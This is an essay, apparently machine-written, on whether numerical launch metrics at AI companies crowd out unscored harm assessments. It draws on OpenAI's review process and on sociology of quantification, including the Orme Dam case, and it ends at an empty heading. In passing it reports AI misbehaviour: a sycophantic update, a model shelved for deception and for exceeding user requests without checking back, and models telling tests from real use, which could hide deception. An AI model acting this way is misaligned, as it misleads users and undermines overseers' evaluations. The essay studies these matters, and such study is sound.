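# Do launch metrics at AI companies displace harm assessments that cannot be scored?

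## How AI companies decide on a launch, and what gets a number

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies that build large AI models release new models and updates several times a year. Before each release, staff test the model, and senior people then decide whether to release it. Most of the tests produce numbers, such as the share of maths problems solved, the share of dangerous requests refused, or the share of trial users who clicked a thumbs-up. A launch metric is a number that a company consults when it decides on a release. Staff also describe some findings in words. For example, a tester who has spent a week with a model might report that it gives in too easily to whatever the user believes. An unscored assessment is a judgement of this kind about possible harm, with no number attached.

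The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens study commensuration, which means comparing different things by expressing them on a common metric. If their theory holds for AI companies, unscored assessments should lose standing wherever numbers are available, a loss called displacement.

### The checks before a release

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the most useful public example of a launch review. The company wrote it after withdrawing a GPT-4o update that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the evaluations OpenAI described standard practice, and estimated that a company checks hundreds of signals before such a release.

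The review starts once engineers have a candidate model. At OpenAI, they test many small training changes separately, combine them into one model and evaluate it. The first evaluations on OpenAI's list are offline, meaning that staff run fixed sets of prompts without any users present. The prompts cover maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. OpenAI treats the scores as a proxy, or measurable substitute, for how useful people will find the model.

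Safety evaluations test whether the model meets a minimum standard. Some are blocking checks, meaning a failure stops the launch; staff only record the results of the others. In May 2025, OpenAI's blocking checks dealt mostly with direct harm by a malicious user. OpenAI also measured hallucination (confident false statements) and deception, but used those scores more to track progress over time than to block a release.

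Companies also assess whether models near the limit of current ability could help someone cause severe harm, for example through cyberattacks or biological weapons. People review the test results and assign a level, High or Critical. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level of cyber capability for Astra, a model then in development, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown that followed. The assessment delayed the release until OpenAI judged its heavier safeguards sufficient, and the company released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

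In red teaming, people inside or outside the company attack the model to find out how it fails. The result is naturally a written finding, such as a description of the messages that got the model to explain something it should have refused. Companies can also score red teaming by having another AI model generate the attacks and counting how many succeed.

Expert hands-on testing depends more openly on judgement than the other checks. Experienced model designers talk with the candidate model at length and judge whether it seems helpful, respectful and consistent with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. Staff call these sessions "vibe checks", and they are meant to catch what the automated tests and user trials miss.

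The last step is an A/B test, which gives randomly chosen users different versions and compares the measured results. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which of two answers people prefer, and patterns of use.

| Check | What comes out | Could it stop a launch in May 2025? |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Scores | No published pass mark; the scores informed the decision |
| Safety evaluations for misuse | Pass or fail against a safety bar | Yes |
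| Tests for hallucination and deception | Scores | Not directly |
| Assessment of severe risks | A level, assigned by judgement | Yes, until safeguards were sufficient |
| Red teaming | Written findings, sometimes success rates | Grouped with the safety evaluations; no published pass mark |
| Expert hands-on testing | An opinion | Only if those deciding chose to heed it |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences, usage figures | No published pass mark; the results informed the decision |

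### What had changed by late 2026

In the same 2025 post, OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals" even when the A/B test looked good.

OpenAI's newer description of the process, *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), follows a model through research, internal use and public release. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) summarises the checks between these stages. A model must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before it moves to the next stage. Staff test its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) before colleagues may use it in ordinary work, and what they observe during that use informs the decision on release. More evaluations follow before public release,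 with outside testers for the most capable models. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI can halt training or postpone the release. These checks concern misuse and models that act outside their instructions. The 2025 post is still the better guide to the role of user ratings and of testers who feel that something is off.

Deception has become a reason to stop a launch. In September 2026 OpenAI decided against releasing GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to the model it had put out weeks before. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, cited high levels of deception and said the model would go beyond what users had asked without checking back.

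Companies also have more numbers than before. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the public safety report for the September launch, consists largely of rates. Resistance to malicious instructions hidden in third-party content rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as its predecessor. Such figures need careful interpretation. OpenAI retired some older tests because recent models scored close to the maximum, and it corrected the results of a misconfigured health test 19 days after launch. It also warned that scores on deliberately hard prompts do not estimate how often harm occurs in ordinary use.

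OpenAI introduced a check in June 2026 that addresses that last gap. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the method. Researchers took past conversations, removed the old model's reply and had the candidate model write a new one. They counted undesirable replies and predicted how often each type would appear after release. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, they registered predictions for 20 types of behaviour in advance. Across several GPT-5-series models, the median prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be predicted as 15. The worst errors were closer to tenfold. The method cannot be expected to measure behaviour rarer than about one message in 200,000.

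Qualitative evidence also has a formal role. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes expert consultation and literature reviews among the inputs to risk assessment. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue training at the frontier. It is harder to determine how much such documents count when the scores look good.

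### Three senses of "cannot be scored"

People who call a harm impossible to score may mean quite different things by it.

Some harms may be unscored only temporarily, because nobody has yet built a measure or added one to the launch review. One example is emotional reliance, in which a user comes to depend on a chatbot for company and support. In May 2025, OpenAI had researchers working on it, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. By September 2026, the company was scoring it, at least for users under 18, as one of six categories in a set of tests built from difficult cases.

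In other cases a measure exists but doesn't capture what the company needs to know. A company can count how often a model deceives people in a test, but the model may deceive people who rely on it at a different rate, because a model that can tell a test from real use may behave differently in each. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use, the model labelled traditional test sets, made up mainly of artificial examples, as tests almost 100% of the time. It gave that label to 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones, so simulating use by replaying real conversations removes much of this problem. It does not help with deception so rare that a million replayed conversations would probably contain none.

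In the remaining sense, a harm cannot be scored because the people affected refuse to have it scored. Suppose a company offers a chatbot that imitates a dead child, built from the child's messages, and the parents object. The company could count complaints or ask people to rate their discomfort from one to five. The parents may reply that the wrong done to their child does not belong on the same scale as user satisfaction, and that accepting a rating would concede that enough satisfied users could outweigh it. They would object even if the measure were perfect. A company that responded by improving its survey would have misunderstood them, though the same response might be right for a worry about emotional reliance.

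### Four forms of displacement

An unscored assessment can lose its standing at several points between a worry in someone's head and a decision to launch.

A harm assessment may never be made, because staff who expect only numbers to count may not write down a concern or may not look for one. This form of displacement is the hardest to document, since an assessment that nobody made leaves no record. The evidence has to come from comparison or testimony, such as a team that stopped writing harm assessments once it had a dashboard, or an employee who tells an interviewer that she kept a worry to herself because she had no data.

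A harm assessment may also exist but go unread by the people deciding on the launch. An investigator would look for a memo written before the decision and for signs that those people never saw it, such as minutes that don't mention it, an access log without their names, or a launch summary that includes the charts but not the memo.

An assessment is outweighed when decision-makers know about it but follow the numbers instead. A record that includes the assessment, the numbers and the reason for the choice would show this. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update is such a record, since the company knew its testers were uneasy and launched because trial users liked the model. One such case proves little about displacement in general, because companies must overrule some evidence whenever it conflicts, and sometimes they are right to. Stronger evidence would be a finding that they overrule unscored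 concerns more often than scored concerns of similar gravity.

Finally, a score may replace the assessment. In that case, a review that used to contain a written paragraph contains only a rating, and nobody at the decision meeting can recover what the paragraph said. A new score alone doesn't show that this has happened. OpenAI's new figure for emotional reliance among teenagers would count as replacement only if decision-makers stopped hearing specialists' opinions when the figure was introduced. If they still hear those opinions, the company has added information.

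### The rival explanation: authority and time

Companies might override unscored concerns for reasons unrelated to scoring. The people who hold these concerns are often ethics staff, employees whose job is to find and reduce harms from their company's AI products, whatever their title. If ethics staff cannot stop a launch, the company will override their concerns with or without a score.

Formal rules make this plausible. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which governs how the company assesses severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, leadership can approve or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. The group only advises, even though the evidence includes plenty of test results. The hallucination and deception scores of May 2025 also support this, since they did not directly block a launch until the company changed its rules.

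Time may matter as much as rank. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI had given testers less than a week for safety checks on a major model, a claim repeated in *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025). A careful written judgement takes days to form and an hour to read, while an automated test can run overnight. OpenAI explained in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it had built automated evaluations to keep pace with more frequent releases, while keeping "deep dives" by experts to make sure the tests measured the right things. A short schedule could leave no time for written judgements even if every manager involved would have preferred to read them. Lambert instead emphasizes researchers' and engineers' habit of trusting what they can measure over a gut feeling.

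The two explanations predict different outcomes. If launch decisions depend on numbers, a team that starts quantifying its concerns should win arguments it used to lose, even if its rank and deadlines stay the same. If they depend on authority, the team will keep losing, and a senior executive's unscored objection will stop a launch that a junior employee's could not. A longer review period would help unscored concerns if the obstacle was time, but would do little if managers discount anything without a number.

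The two explanations are usually hard to tell apart in real cases, because a number can give authority to the person who presents it. A junior employee may get a hearing with a chart that she would not get with a paragraph. If she then wins, her authority came from the number, so the result fits both explanations. The best evidence would therefore come from cases where the same people, under the same deadline, weigh the same concern with and without a score.

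## What Espeland and Stevens' theory predicts

Espeland and Stevens set out their theory in two articles, published in 1998 and 2008, neither of which concerns AI. The 1998 article opens with the case of a liberal arts college that had given its professors a generous and unexpected raise. Some of the professors thought the college underpaid its other staff and offered to share the money. The administrators refused, explaining that they had given the raise to improve the college's place in magazine rankings, which count faculty salaries, rather than for the professors' sake. The professors had been thinking about what colleagues owe each other, which the ranking formula did not count.

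### How a difference of kind becomes a difference of amount

The 1998 article defines commensuration as any comparison on a common metric, such as price, exam marks or rank. One college might have a fine theatre department, while another trains most of the nurses in its county. They differ in kind, so it makes little sense to ask how far one is ahead of the other. Once a magazine ranks them 31st and 38th, one is seven places ahead, and the lower college can work out what would close the gap.

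To find out whether an update has made its chatbot worse for lonely users, an AI company might choose a category, such as replies that encourage dependence, and write a rule for deciding which replies belong in it. Staff would apply the rule to a sample of conversations and divide the number of matches by the total. They would then compare this rate with the old model's, and perhaps with the change in user ratings.

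Measurement therefore depends on classification and on negotiated conventions about what is being measured, as Mennicken and Espeland (2019) point out in *What's New with Numbers?*, a review of two decades of research. In her foreword to Mennicken and Salais' *The New Politics of Numbers* (2022), Espeland observes that coding, the sorting of descriptions into standard categories, often takes hundreds of decisions about whether something belongs in a category.

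Staff discard information at each step. A conversation in which the chatbot told a widower that it understood him better than his daughters did becomes one of 212 flagged replies, with the same weight as the other 211. Espeland and Stevens don't regard this loss as a mistake. It lets a committee compare two rates in a minute, when nobody could read a million conversations before a launch. They trace the ambition to weigh every good on one scale to Plato, who hoped it would make people less controlled by their passions. Aristotle disagreed because he thought goods differ in ways that no single scale captures.

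### Why a common metric gives some people power

Espeland and Stevens treat commensuration as a form of power. The people who choose the categories and the unit decide which differences can count later, often before anyone else knows there is a choice to argue about. By the launch meeting, people are arguing about whether the rate went up.

In *Islands of Qualities in an Ocean of Quantification* (Ossandón, Espeland and Sauder, 2021), Michael Sauder, a sociologist who studied university rankings with Espeland, recalls the pressure to be practical when his own university asked him about them. He says he could have shown the problems with each number, but then nothing would have got done. The conversation stays on the number unless somebody has the time and resources to question it.

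Numbers also let people judge work from far away. Espeland takes up Peter Miller and Nikolas Rose's idea of "governing at a distance". A dean who cannot assess a biologist's research, for example, can still read a citation count. She adds that a judgement looks more certain the further it travels from the people who made it. In an AI company, the tester who estimated that 0.3% of replies encourage dependence may know that half of the cases were borderline, while an executive three levels up sees only the percentage.

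This power can also constrain the people at the top. Espeland's foreword for Mennicken and Salais mentions Magna Carta, which required one measure of wine, ale and corn throughout the realm so that nobody could cheat common people with arbitrary measures. A published pass mark for a safety test could similarly restrain an executive, because outsiders could tell if the company lowered it.

### What is at stake in refusing a common scale

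Some people reject the common metric altogether. If two things are incommensurable, no shared scale can rank them. The philosopher Joseph Raz, on whom Espeland and Stevens draw, gave a test for incommensurability when neither of two options seems better. If the options were equal in value, a slight improvement to one would make it better than the other. If it doesn't, they were not equal, and no common scale ranked them.

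Suppose a manager must either release a chatbot that imitates a dead child or honour the parents' objection, and finds neither choice better. An engineer then tells her that user satisfaction will be two points higher than expected. If this brings her no closer to a decision, she was not treating satisfaction and the objection as two quantities of the same thing. But she might instead be unsure how much each is worth, so the test is only convincing for someone who understands both options well.

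Raz also argued that refusing some comparisons is part of what a relationship is, so a person who would name a price for a friendship hasn't understood friendship. Espeland and Stevens see this as the cognitive side, since people learn how to treat a thing partly by learning what they may not trade it for. They expect disputes where spheres of life that value things differently meet. A commercial product that imitates a family member is a clear example.

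The political side concerns who gets to declare a value non-negotiable. Yavapai residents of an Arizona reservation tried to do this when a proposed dam threatened to force them off their ancestral land, a dispute Espeland examined in *Legally Mediated Identity* (1994). People who take this position risk having officials call it irrational or leave the value out of the comparison because it has no number.

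A company's decision to launch or not shows which option it chose on one occasion. It doesn't show that anyone measured both options on one scale, or that a larger audience would have changed the outcome. This weakens a reply that a manager might make, that the company has to either launch or not and so makes the trade-off whether or not anyone admits it. The manager is right, though, that the meeting has to end in a decision, so people who refuse to supply a number need some other way to make sure that the decision-makers take account of them.

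### Numbers that mark and numbers that commensurate

The 2008 article widens the subject to quantification, which includes all production and communication of numbers. Espeland and Stevens distinguish numbers that mark from numbers that commensurate. A marking number, such as the one on a football shirt, identifies something without measuring it. A commensurating number places something on a scale with other things.

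A company can use numbers first to mark a complaint about a chatbot and later to count it. When a user writes in, the support system may label the message as ticket 4471, which only marks it, and anyone who wants to know what the user said can look up the ticket. Later, staff count the tickets in each category and compare the totals, and the message becomes one unit in a total. Its content then reaches the launch meeting only if somebody opens the ticket.

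Numbers also differ in how much arithmetic is meaningful with them. In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens, who is not the Stevens of the two articles, sorted measurement scales into four levels on this basis.

| Level | What the numbers support | Example from an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Same or different | A ticket number |
| Ordinal | Order, but not the size of the gaps | A risk level of High or Critical |
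| Interval | Size of the gaps, but no true zero | A rating computed from which of two models users prefer |
| Ratio | Gaps and proportions | The share of replies that staff flagged |

People make mistakes when they do arithmetic that a scale doesn't support. Suppose reviewers grade the severity of each concern from 1 to 4. Version A of a model has two concerns, both graded 3. Version B has one graded 1 and one graded 4. The averages are 3 for A and 2.5 for B, so B looks safer. But the grades only rank harms. If the company had labelled the same four grades 1, 2, 3 and 10, the ranking would be the same, but the averages would be 3 for A and 5.5 for B, so A would look safer. By averaging, the reviewers judged how much worse the worst grade is than the others, probably without noticing.

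It is harder to say whether a pass-or-fail verdict counts as quantification. In *The Sociology of Quantification*, a review of eight books, Berman and Hirschman (2018) suggest that a yes-or-no rating of an organisation's social value may not be quantification, but that the process behind it closely resembles calculating a score. The same applies to a check that can block a launch, because staff may have reached the verdict by comparing a rate with a threshold.

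### The five dimensions of quantification

Espeland and Stevens describe five dimensions along which sociologists can study numbers, the first of which they call work. Producing a number takes training, time and money, but the finished figure shows little trace of that labour, such as the hundreds of coding decisions that Espeland mentions. A small ethics team without engineers or access to usage data may be unable to produce a number that colleagues find credible, however sound its judgement.

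Reactivity means that people change their behaviour because they are being measured. The best-known example is American law schools, which reorganised much of their work around a magazine's ranking.

Supervisors can use a measure to discipline people by holding each person to it, and people may start to hold themselves to it. Mennicken and Espeland cite Miller and Ted O'Leary's study of standard costing, a system of setting expected costs in advance, which managers used to control labour at the turn of the twentieth century.

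Numbers have authority partly because people find them accurate or useful, and partly because people associate them with objectivity. People can trust figures without checking them. When Cicero accused Gaius Verres of corruption in 70 BC, he asked his listeners to attend to some tedious figures on the profits of tax collection. Mennicken and Espeland note that the calculations were suspect and question how well the audience could follow them, but Cicero evidently expected the figures to persuade people.

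The remaining dimension, aesthetics, is the appeal of numbers and of the charts that display them. Mennicken and Espeland begin their review with Mark Koester, a software developer who made eye-catching graphics about his activities in 2017. He had completed 2,137 tasks, run 2,941 km and read 21,687 pages from 62 books. The page count looks impressive, but readers can't tell from it whether any of the books was good. In a launch review, a chart of a rising metric has a similar visual advantage over a page of careful prose.

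### Five predictions for AI launches

The five predictions below apply Espeland and Stevens' theory to launch decisions at AI companies. Espeland and Stevens made no forecasts about these companies, so if a prediction fails, the theory may have been misapplied rather than wrong.

The theory predicts that decision-makers will give a concern less weight when it is described in words than when it comes with a number. A score puts the concern on a scale, so people can compare it with a gain in user ratings. An unscored concern has no amount to compare, and a busy committee can easily treat it as zero. The effect should be strongest among senior people who never saw the tests, because they depend most on information that is easy to pass up the hierarchy. Experiments on quantification fixation, the tendency to favour the option that is better on whichever attribute is given as a number, are relevant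 to this mechanism. Evidence that reviewers stop launches as often over unscored concerns as over equally grave scored ones would count against the prediction.

The theory also predicts that people with unscored concerns will come under pressure to turn them into metrics. In the conversation with Ossandón and colleagues, Sauder describes this happening in universities. A department that has judged a candidate on the quality of her work may justify the choice with numbers that played no part in it, because numbers are easy to communicate to people higher up. A manager at an AI company would create the same pressure, without ordering anything, by always asking how many users a problem affects. An ethics team would then reach its judgment first and look for a statistic to support it afterwards.

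The evidence would contradict the theory if ethics staff quantified mainly because counting reveals harms they would otherwise miss, and if colleagues accepted their written findings without asking for figures. Interviewers could check this by asking staff whether they reached their judgement before or after they had a number.

The theory predicts that effort will move towards whatever the company scores. Espeland and Sauder met law school staff who resented the energy that went into producing material for the rankings. They also saw people who were good at managing the numbers take over administrative jobs. The change need not involve dishonesty, because engineers will work more on a benchmark if the company promotes them for improving it.

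Berman and Hirschman retell a more deliberate case from Robert Saldin's study of American health reform. The Congressional Budget Office estimated the cost of proposed laws over their first ten years. Legislators included a long-term care insurance scheme whose members would pay premiums from the first day but could claim nothing for five years. The scheme seemed to make a lot of money over ten years, but it would have cost $2 trillion over forty, and the government never put it into effect.

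A team can also do well on a two-week A/B test with a change whose harm takes six months to appear. The prediction that effort will shift to scored work would fail if a company introduced a new score and its staff still spent as many hours on unscored work as before, and did it to the same standard. Hours are a better measure than share of total work, because a growing safety team could add scored work without cutting unscored work.

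The theory predicts that some harms should get more attention once a company counts them. If metrics displace unscored harms by drawing attention to whatever is scored, a harm should benefit from being scored. A worry that staff used to describe as "users seem to be getting attached" may get more attention when it is reported as a rate that doubled between two versions. If companies still put user ratings ahead of newly counted harms as often as before, that would count against the prediction.

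However, putting a number on a harm is probably not enough to get it taken seriously. Berman and Hirschman report the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry's finding that a United Nations office put great effort into human rights indicators that almost nobody used. She called the result "a tool kit without a clientele." The harm that is taken seriously may also be narrower than the one that first worried people. For example, a count of users who say they depend on a chatbot leaves out those who depend on it but would never say so.

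People who declare a value incommensurable should be able to win if they have outside backing. If they refuse to have a harm scored, it is left out of the comparison, and a company can easily ignore it and proceed without them. A court, a regulator or an organised public can make them harder to ignore. In the Yavapai dispute, for instance, officials could not simply go ahead with the dam, because a federal law required the government to prepare an environmental impact statement.

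This prediction would be weakened if refusals succeeded equally often with and without backing, or if backed groups won only after agreeing to a score. Because powerful allies help almost anyone, the test must also compare regulator-backed groups that refuse a score with those that supply one. If both do equally well, the regulator's support explains their success and the claim of incommensurability adds nothing to the explanation.

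### Why displacement should be uneven

In Espeland and Stevens' theory, numbers can sideline a concern or rescue one, depending on who uses them, for what purpose and in what setting. Without those conditions, the theory would fit every outcome and be worthless. Espeland and Stevens compare numbers with the utterances that the philosopher J. L. Austin studied. Saying "I do" marries two people at a wedding but not at a rehearsal. Similarly, a hallucination rate of 4% may be a curiosity in a research report but a reason to cancel a release when the company has set a limit of 3%.

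Their example of counting that helped a marginal group is the sexologist Alfred Kinsey's 1948 study of American men. Kinsey used a scale from 0 (exclusively heterosexual) to 6 (exclusively homosexual), which turned a supposed difference of kind into one of degree. Activists took a figure of 10% from his work. Espeland recalls in the foreword to Mennicken and Salais that this figure became the widely accepted estimate of the gay population in the United States, and that measures of sexual behaviour shaped the gay rights movement.

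Kinsey had reported more narrowly that about 10% of the white men he studied had been more or less exclusively homosexual for at least three years. His sample was not random, so the figure was a weak estimate for the population, but it let activists present gay people as a group too large for politicians to dismiss. An ethics team might likewise gain more from a rough count than from an accurate description. But if opponents discredit the count, they may also discredit the concern.

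Whether people keep using judgement alongside numbers also depends on the setting. In the conversation with Ossandón and colleagues, Espeland says that American universities still deliberate about quality when they hire people and when they grant tenure, a permanent post. Colleagues read the candidate's articles, and outside experts write letters interpreting the record. The department may also have to report citation counts, but someone can still argue that an article in an obscure journal is excellent. Universities do this because each decision matters a great deal and they have months to make it. By analogy, unscored assessments should be less likely to be displaced before the launch of a major new model than before a routine update. Finding that pattern would also support the rival explanation that time is the real constraint.

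The number of competing metrics may matter too. Berman and Hirschman note that business schools face several rankings and can stress the one that suits them, whereas a single ranking dominates law schools. An AI company whose metrics conflict may have to rely more on somebody's judgement than one that has settled on a single headline figure. Berman and Hirschman also recall that people ignore many numbers once they are produced, and use others to justify decisions they would have made anyway. If a company used a good score to justify a launch it would have made anyway, the score and a neglected warning would appear together even though the score did not influence the decision.

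Replacing some judgement with a number does not always harm the people affected. Berman and Hirschman point to New Jersey, which replaced bail hearings with algorithmic risk assessments. In the first six months, the state's jail population fell by roughly 20%. They grant that critics could object to the formula, but the bail system it replaced had badly disadvantaged poor defendants. An AI company's unscored judgements may also be flawed if, for example, a reviewer worries about harms to people like herself and overlooks harms to others.

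Mennicken and Espeland go further and caution against unifying accounts of quantification. They think a single theory would miss how varied and ambiguous people's uses of numbers are. They prefer to ask, in each setting, what uncertainty the numbers are supposed to address, how they affect power, and what they lead people to notice or miss. The answers can differ within a single company. Engineers may use a deception rate to find faults in a model, and the communications department may use the same rate to reassure the public.

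This caution limits what anyone can conclude from the five predictions. They give the direction of each effect and some conditions under which to expect it, but not its size. Some of them could also be wrong while others are right. If a company pressed its ethics staff for metrics but still heeded written warnings, for example, that would be a reason to drop one prediction and keep the other.

### Porter on distrusted experts

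In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argued that experts more often adopt strict quantitative rules when powerful outsiders distrust them. This may explain why some groups feel more pressure to quantify than others. Berman and Hirschman describe the book as the one work that everyone in the field cites.

He supported this by contrasting two professions. In the mid-nineteenth century, British actuaries told Parliament that no fixed formula could show whether a life insurance company was sound, and that the task needed a skilled person's judgement. They could say this because they were gentlemen whom other gentlemen trusted. The US Army Corps of Engineers was in a weaker position in the twentieth century, when railways, electricity companies and rival government agencies attacked its plans for dams and waterways. The Corps developed increasingly detailed rules for comparing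 costs with benefits, which helped it to answer the charge that it chose projects to please politicians.

If Porter is right, a weak ethics team will feel more pressure to quantify than a strong one. The authority explanation and the theory of commensuration would then describe two stages of one process, in which a team with low standing seeks numbers and those numbers may or may not raise its standing. OpenAI's hands-on testers are hard to explain on Porter's account, because the company valued them as experienced specialists but in 2025 still put favourable user ratings ahead of their unease.

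Porter's argument also affects how to read comparisons between teams. Suppose a survey found that ethics teams with many metrics lose more arguments than teams with few. The metrics could still be helping. Those teams might have adopted them because nobody was listening, and might have lost even more often without them. Following the same team before and after it starts to quantify would be more informative.

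A rule protects experts from suspicion of bias because other people can apply it and get the same result, but this also makes the experts easier to do without. An ethics team that turns its judgement into an automated test may win the next dispute over a launch. The company can then run the test without consulting the team, even on later models whose harms the team did not anticipate.

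## What measurement did to unmeasured work outside AI

Espeland did her fieldwork on the Arizona dam before she and Stevens published their theory, and the theory draws a good deal on that work, so the case is not an independent test. But it shows in detail how officials put numbers on something its owners refused to price, and the owners won. Later researchers studied law schools and schoolteachers, whose own work others had begun to score.

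### How planners scored the Yavapai's land

For about forty years the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that builds dams in the western United States, wanted to build Orme Dam where the Salt and Verde rivers meet near Phoenix. The dam would have stored Colorado River water and protected the city from floods. According to *Waters Resist* (Cooper, 2020), the reservoir would also have covered nearly two-thirds of the Fort McDowell reservation, home to some 400 people, along with the tribal cemetery. Congress authorised the dam in 1968. The statute, now the U.S. Code's *Orme Dam and Reservoir* section, provided for relocation and eminent domain (compulsory purchase by the government), so the Fort McDowell Yavapai could not stop the dam merely by refusing to sell.

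For the first thirty years, the Bureau's planning documents did not mention the Yavapai. That changed because of the National Environmental Policy Act of 1970, which requires federal agencies to describe the likely effects of a major project and of the alternatives, including doing nothing. The Bureau was slow to see that the law mattered. Its first analysis of the dam's effect on the Yavapai came in 1976, when outside consultants reasoned that a people who had survived earlier forced removals would probably survive another. The residents were furious. The Bureau later rescinded the document and started a much larger study in 1978.

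The people who designed the new study were mostly planners, sociologists and biologists whom the Bureau had hired because of NEPA. In *The Struggle for Water*, a review of Espeland's book of the same name, Dobbin (1999) contrasts them with the older engineers, who had argued for the dam on its technical merits for decades and continued to. The newcomers wanted the public to have a say and the method to stand up in court. They chose a formal model for comparing plans. Espeland knew their work firsthand because she worked on the study for a year as a social analyst.

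The planners compared different effects on several common scales. A cost-benefit analysis gave the reservation a market price. A survey of public values turned people's preferences into numbers by asking which trade-offs they would make. A "Social Well-Being Account" rated each social effect of a plan, multiplied the rating by a weight and added up the results. Its total combined the forced removal of the Yavapai with the removal of some white residents and the reduction of floods.

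This last method is a compensatory rule, meaning that a high score on one attribute can make up for a low score on another. Suppose, using invented figures, that analysts rate the removal of the Yavapai at −10 with a weight of 5, and flood safety at +6 with a weight of 9. The removal contributes −50 and flood safety +54, so the plan scores +4 overall. The analysts have counted the Yavapai's loss and weighted it heavily, but enough flood protection can still outweigh it.

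NEPA required agencies to consider environmental values that nobody had yet quantified. It did not require them to quantify those values, but agencies and their consultants responded with manuals for measuring quality of life and the beauty of a view. A rule written to protect unscored judgement could have the same result, since staff may comply by inventing a score.

### Why the residents refused

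The Yavapai told Espeland that their land was part of who they were. Their ancestors had lived and died on it, and they did not think their children could be Yavapai anywhere else. Any price, however high, therefore misdescribed the loss. By 1973 the reservation's market value was about $33 million, or $75,000 per resident, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Orme dam and the Yavapai* (1981). When residents said the land was not for sale, some officials assumed they were bargaining for more.

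The model also left out the past, because it compared plans by how each would change the future. A fact that was the same under every plan made no difference. In 1903 President Theodore Roosevelt had promised the Yavapai that nobody would force them off this land again. One resident asked Espeland where in all the studies it said that "You shouldn't break a promise". An analyst could have given a broken promise a negative score, but that would have implied that enough stored water could make up for it.

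The analysts did write a short account of the earlier removals and used it to justify the large weight they gave to the land. The account appeared in the final social report, which few people saw, but not in the environmental impact statement, which many more people read. Of the forms of displacement set out earlier, this comes closest to replacement by a score, because the history reached most readers only as part of the weight given to the land.

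The residents also had a practical reason to distrust a common scale. The simplest one counted people, and a small group that agrees to such a comparison usually loses. Cooper quotes a 1975 editorial in Arizona's largest newspaper that found it inconceivable for a court to put 456 people ahead of more than a million.

The residents still took part in the study, because most thought a boycott was too risky. They gave long interviews and also campaigned outside the study. In September 1981 nearly a hundred of them, about a quarter of the community, walked 32 miles to the state capitol in temperatures of up to 43°C. They presented the march as a re-enactment of 1875, when the government drove their ancestors some 200 miles to another reservation in midwinter. They gave the governor a scroll written on bark, which they hoped bureaucrats would find hard to file away.

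### Whether the planning numbers hurt or helped

Later in 1981 Interior Secretary James Watt decided against Orme Dam, which surprised many people. Cultural Survival, an organisation that supports indigenous peoples, had expected the Bureau's study to recommend the dam because business and political interests backed it.

The study's own figures had weakened the case for building Orme Dam. The Christian Science Monitor reported that the plan with Orme Dam would cost $764 million, and a plan with a dam on an uninhabited stretch of another river would cost $746 million. The project manager for the Army Corps of Engineers said it was hard to find any difference in flood control between them. An advisory committee appointed by the governor then recommended the alternative. It cited the cost, the harm to the Yavapai, and the likelihood that lawsuits would delay Orme Dam for years.

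Whether measurement helped the Yavapai depended on what was measured. The price of the land and the social score misrepresented them and would have let a large enough benefit outweigh them. The figures for cost and flood control helped them, and nobody had claimed that concrete or flood levels were beyond comparison. *The Struggle for Water*, another review of the book, by McCool, credits both the tribe and "an alienated group of number-crunching bureaucrats" with stopping the dam. In *Bureaucratizing Democracy, Democratizing Bureaucracy* (2000), Espeland herself concludes that the models brought more groups into the Bureau's decisions but strictly controlled how those groups could express what they valued.

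Because the options were nearly tied, no one can tell from this case how large a measured advantage the Yavapai's refusal could have overcome. If Orme Dam had been $200 million cheaper, the same march and scroll might have failed.

Espeland gives much of the credit to the law, because NEPA forced the Bureau to draw up alternatives. She thinks that without an acceptable one, it would surely have built the dam. A comparison in The Christian Science Monitor supports her. Before NEPA, the Seneca people of New York fought Kinzua Dam, which would flood most of their reservation. They had a treaty signed by George Washington's government, and opponents of the dam had identified cheaper alternatives. President Kennedy turned the Seneca down, and in 1964 workers dug up their graves ahead of the rising water. The two disputes differed in many other ways, but the Seneca's defeat suggests that cheaper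 alternatives and a treaty were not enough to stop a dam.

The law also helped people who had not claimed that anything was beyond price. The plan that replaced Orme Dam included another new dam, Cliff Dam. According to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Reclamation and Arizona*, environmental groups sued in 1985, arguing that Cliff Dam endangered nesting bald eagles and that the Bureau had not properly described the alternatives. Two years later, they reached an agreement with Arizona's members of Congress to drop the dam. They succeeded because the law let them delay the project and expose it to scrutiny.

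Orme Dam therefore fits the prediction that people who refuse a common scale can win with outside backing, but it does not show how much the refusal itself contributed. Environmentalists, churches and taxpayers' groups also opposed the dam, some purely because of its cost. Espeland (2002) argues in *Lessons learned from a small native American community* that asserting a distinct identity was an effective way to challenge a powerful bureaucracy. The sympathetic television coverage of the march makes this plausible, since a dispute over $18 million would probably not have made the evening news.

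Planning also shaped what the planners measured. For years federal agencies refused to invest in the reservation because they expected the dam to flood it. Supporters of the dam then pointed to the undeveloped land as proof that the Yavapai were wasting it. The tribe's economic planner called this a self-fulfilling prophecy, a term Espeland and Sauder also use for one of their findings about law schools.

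### What law schools did for a ranking

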